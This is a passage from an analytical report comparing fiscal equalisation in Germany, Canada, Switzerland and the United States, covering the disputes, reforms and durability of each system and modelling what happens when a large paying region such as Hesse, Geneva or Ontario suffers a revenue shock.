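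Hesse and Baden-Württemberg were open to the idea. Lars Klingbeil, the federal finance minister, objected that it would punish voters and strengthen extreme parties, according to n-tv's *Klingbeil lehnt Söders Bestrafung für Berlin und Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026). The law professor Kyrill-Alexander Schwarz finds the motive politically understandable, but argues in *Die goldenen Zügel im Bundesstaat* (2026) that current constitutional law gives no basis for such a clause.

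The clause would need the Bundesrat's consent, so it is unlikely to pass. It would also make equalisation worse as insurance, because voters in a region whose main industry has collapsed may well turn to protest parties, and the region could then lose its payments just when its own revenue had gone.

### Canada: a revolt without payers

Alberta makes no payments under Equalization, but on 18 October 2021 about 62 per cent of those who voted there wanted to remove the commitment to it from Canada's constitution. The vote did not lead to an amendment, which would need the approval of the federal Parliament and at least seven provinces with at least half of the population. Most provinces either receive Equalization or might one day. Jason Kenney, then Alberta's premier, had presented the vote mainly as a way to gain bargaining power, but two years later the federal government renewed the formula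 with only minor technical changes.

Even a successful amendment would not have ended the payments, because an ordinary federal law authorises them. Ending the payments would have lowered federal taxes only if Parliament had also chosen to lower them.

Recipients have complained at least as loudly. In December 2004 Newfoundland and Labrador's premier, Danny Williams, had Canadian flags taken down from provincial buildings because rising oil revenue was reducing his province's Equalization payments. A month later Ottawa agreed to offset the reductions and paid $2 billion in advance. Saskatchewan challenged the cap on recipients in court in 2007, but a newly elected government dropped the case the following year. Newfoundland and Labrador sued in 2024 over the cap and because the formula leaves out the cost of serving scattered communities. A newly elected government dropped that case too,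 in 2026, so no court has settled whether a province can enforce the constitutional commitment.

Alberta's resentment eventually led to a vote on leaving Canada. On 19 October 2026, about three quarters of voters chose to stay. They may still dislike Equalization, but they evidently did not think that it and Alberta's other grievances were worth leaving for.

Canada's current equalisation law expires in March 2029, but Parliament can rewrite the formula at any time without any province's consent. If Ontario lost a tenth of its revenue in 2027-28, its payment would first rise in 2029-30, the first year of the renewed law. Ottawa would know about the increase in advance and could limit it, as it limited payments with the growth rule in 2009.

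### Switzerland: a bargain among cantons

In November 2004, 64 per cent of Swiss voters and a large majority of the cantons approved constitutional changes that divided tasks between the Confederation and the cantons and created the present equalisation system, which started in 2008. The rich cantons of Zug, Schwyz and Nidwalden voted against the changes.

These three cantons have had to pay ever since, and they cannot turn to a court to strike down the equalisation law, as Bavaria does. The Swiss constitution obliges the Federal Supreme Court to apply federal laws even if it considers them unconstitutional, so a payer canton has to bargain in parliament or with the other cantons.

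The Swiss parliament used to set the size of the contributions every four years, and paying and receiving cantons fought over the figure each time. In 2014 the government proposed a cut because the poorest cantons had risen above the law's target. The receiving cantons have the stronger position in the Council of States, the upper chamber, where most cantons have two seats whatever their size. In 2015 parliament settled on about half of the proposed cut.

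The cantonal governments then worked out a compromise, and parliament adopted most of it with effect from 2020. The recipient cantons accepted a guarantee fixed at 86.5 per cent of the average, below what the poorest cantons had reached, in return for certainty that it would not drop further. The paying cantons' share of the bill was set at the constitutional minimum. The Confederation left the money it saved in the system, partly as temporary payments to the cantons that lost out.

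The guarantee removed the regular fight over the amount but made the total grow automatically. That helps explain the record payments due in 2027 and the new objection from Schwyz. Zug will pay about 4,000 francs net per resident that year, several times the 880 euros per resident that Bavaria gave up in 2025. Zug has not tried to leave the system, perhaps because it keeps about four fifths of each extra franc that the formula counts.

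### The United States: fourteen years of revenue sharing

The United States once ran a general grant programme, called general revenue sharing, with a mildly equalising formula. President Nixon signed it into law in October 1972. It promised 30 billion dollars over five years, a third for state governments and two thirds for cities, towns and counties, with few conditions on how they spent it.

Congress calculated each state's amount in two ways and used the more generous one. One of the formulas gave each state a weight:

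weight = population × (state and local taxes ÷ residents' income) × (national income per head ÷ state income per head)

The last factor favoured poor states. If a small state lost a tenth of both its income and its tax revenue, the middle factor would stay the same and the last would rise by 11 per cent, raising its payment by about the same proportion. In the first year the payments equalled roughly 5 per cent of state and local tax revenue, so the increase would have been worth about half a per cent of revenue, or a twentieth of the loss.

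Congress renewed general revenue sharing in 1976. In 1980, when many states had budget surpluses and the federal government had a deficit, Congress dropped the states from the programme. Local governments received money until 1986, when Congress let the law expire. By then the payments cost about 4.6 billion dollars a year, only about 2 per cent of the 221 billion dollar federal deficit, but almost nobody except mayors and county officials defended them.

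### What made the systems last

The German, Swiss and Canadian systems have each lasted more than sixty years, counting their earlier versions, while the American programme lasted fourteen. The table compares them on the features that might explain the difference.

| | Germany | Switzerland | Canada | United States, revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | about 1950 | 1959 | 1957 | 1972, ended 1986 |
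| In the constitution | Duty and outline of the system | Duty and the payers' minimum share | Commitment only, since 1982 | No |
| Review | New talks on demand after 2030 | Regular reports to parliament | Law expires every five years | Law expired every three to five years |
| National share of the money | 36% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Payer regions | 4 of 16 | A minority of 26 | None | None |

Constitutional protection is the explanation that best fits the pattern, since only the unprotected programme ended. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada's programme ran for 25 years before the commitment entered the constitution. Protection also does much more to keep a system in existence than to keep it generous. Ottawa cut Equalization by 16.7 billion dollars between 2009 and 2017 without breaking any constitutional rule that a court has enforced. The rate of compensation matters as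 much as the scheme's existence to a region hoping to insure itself.

Regular reviews can help an equalisation system survive or help end it. Germany's 2019 expiry date pushed the sixteen Länder and the federal government into a settlement, and the Swiss reports gave the cantons shared figures to argue about. In the United States, every renewal of revenue sharing gave Congress another chance to shrink the programme. The German constitution requires some form of equalisation, so politicians have to replace a law that expires, whereas Congress could let revenue sharing lapse.

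When the national government funds equalisation, rich regions don't pay poorer ones directly, and the political conflict moves to the national budget. Canada has kept its payments but capped them, while the United States ended its own. In Switzerland and Germany, the national government and the regions share the cost, so a national government short of money cannot end the whole scheme by itself. If AI reduced revenue nationwide, equalisation funded only by federal taxes would have to compete with all other spending for a shrinking budget.

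Making equalisation payments less visible has not prevented disputes over them. German payers now give up VAT instead of sending money, but in May Bavaria's finance minister told the public that his Land pays nearly a billion euros a month, enough for almost 150,000 teachers. Canadian provinces don't make equalisation payments, yet Albertans voted against equalisation. Switzerland publishes how much each canton must pay every year and has had fewer open conflicts than Germany or Canada. In the United States, low visibility may even have hurt revenue sharing, because few voters knew which local services it paid for.

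A small group of paying regions is easy to outvote, which protects a system in parliament. But when there are fewer payers, each one pays more and has more to gain from fighting the system. Bavaria's 58 per cent share gives it a reason to sue. Payers are similarly outnumbered in Switzerland, but they contribute at a lower rate and have no court to hear a challenge. Canada and the United States have no payer regions, but this has not clearly protected their programmes, since Canada's faced a hostile referendum and the American one ended.

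In all three surviving systems, the national government also paid for the hard changes. Germany did this in its 2016 agreement, Switzerland in its 2020 reform, and Canada through four years of extra payments to its poorer provinces after Ontario qualified for equalisation. This approach depends on the national government being able to afford it. A regional collapse in an otherwise growing country would leave it able to pay, but a general loss of income tax might not.

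### When a large payer becomes a recipient

Hesse and Geneva both remain payers after the test shock. A larger collapse could turn either into a recipient, and the remaining payers would then lose money and an ally.

North Rhine-Westphalia went from paying into German equalisation to receiving money from it in 2010. It had been paying only small amounts by then, so the switch cost the other states little. Bavaria and Hesse sued in 2013, but their main complaint was how much Berlin received.

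The next table shows what would happen if Hesse lost about 9.5 billion euros, or 30 per cent of its own counted revenue. It applies the 2025 rules without the temporary relief and leaves all other revenue unchanged.

| VAT adjustment, billion euros | 2025 | After Hesse loses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | −11.7 | −12.6 |
| Baden-Württemberg | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| Hesse | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| Hamburg | −0.3 | −0.5 |
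| North Rhine-Westphalia | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| The other eleven Länder | +19.0 | +16.6 |

Hesse would also get about 650 million euros in general top-ups from the federal government. Bavaria would pay 0.9 billion euros more. North Rhine-Westphalia would become a payer, although its own taxes had not changed. The eleven poorer Länder would together lose 2.4 billion euros.

The new group of payers would have 21 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, one more than today's payers. They could not block an ordinary law or even a constitutional amendment, which needs 46 votes to pass and so 24 to block. They could still go to the Federal Constitutional Court, and any three of them could demand new talks after 2030. The court held in 2016 that the constitution leaves no room for a Land to secede, when it rejected a complaint from a Bavarian who wanted a referendum on independence.

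The poorer Länder could use their large majority to protect themselves, for instance by asking for bigger federal top-ups. They would not want to lower the rate, because most of them depend on it more than Hesse would.

In Switzerland, if Geneva lost 38 per cent of its tax base, enough to end its contribution, the poorer cantons would eventually receive roughly a billion francs a year less. The other payer cantons would pay only about 100 million more, and the Confederation would save more than 600 million. Zurich and Zug would therefore have little reason to revolt, but the poorer cantons would have a strong one.

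A revenue loss takes four years to affect the payments, so the recipient cantons would have time to use their votes in the Council of States and ask for the money the Confederation saves. If parliament changed the law against their wishes, eight cantons could force a national vote on it. No canton can leave the scheme on its own.

Ontario, Canada's largest province, has already become a recipient of equalisation. Under the test shock it would receive much more, and the five poorer provinces would receive less. None of the five has a veto, but together they hold 117 of the 343 seats in the House of Commons and Ontario holds 122, so a coalition in favour of a larger total is easy to imagine. Paying Ontario its full claim while keeping the other five at their present payments would cost Ottawa about 10 billion dollars more a year. Taxpayers across the country would pay for it, including those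 in Alberta and British Columbia, which have 80 seats.

If Ottawa kept the total fixed instead, the largest cut would fall on Quebec, the province that could most credibly secede. In its 1995 referendum, 49.4 per cent voted for sovereignty, and in 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. An independent Quebec would lose all of its Equalization, which has long been an argument for staying. That argument would weaken after Ontario's collapse, because Quebec would be receiving 5.7 billion dollars a year less.

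In the United States, a rich state that became poor would have no payers to turn to. No formula would treat it as a recipient until its income had fallen well below the level at which the Medicaid floor stops applying, so a rescue would need a vote in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, where Wyoming has as many seats as New York, and senators from states that had escaped the loss could block the rescue. The state could not leave the Union unilaterally either, under a Supreme Court ruling of 1869.
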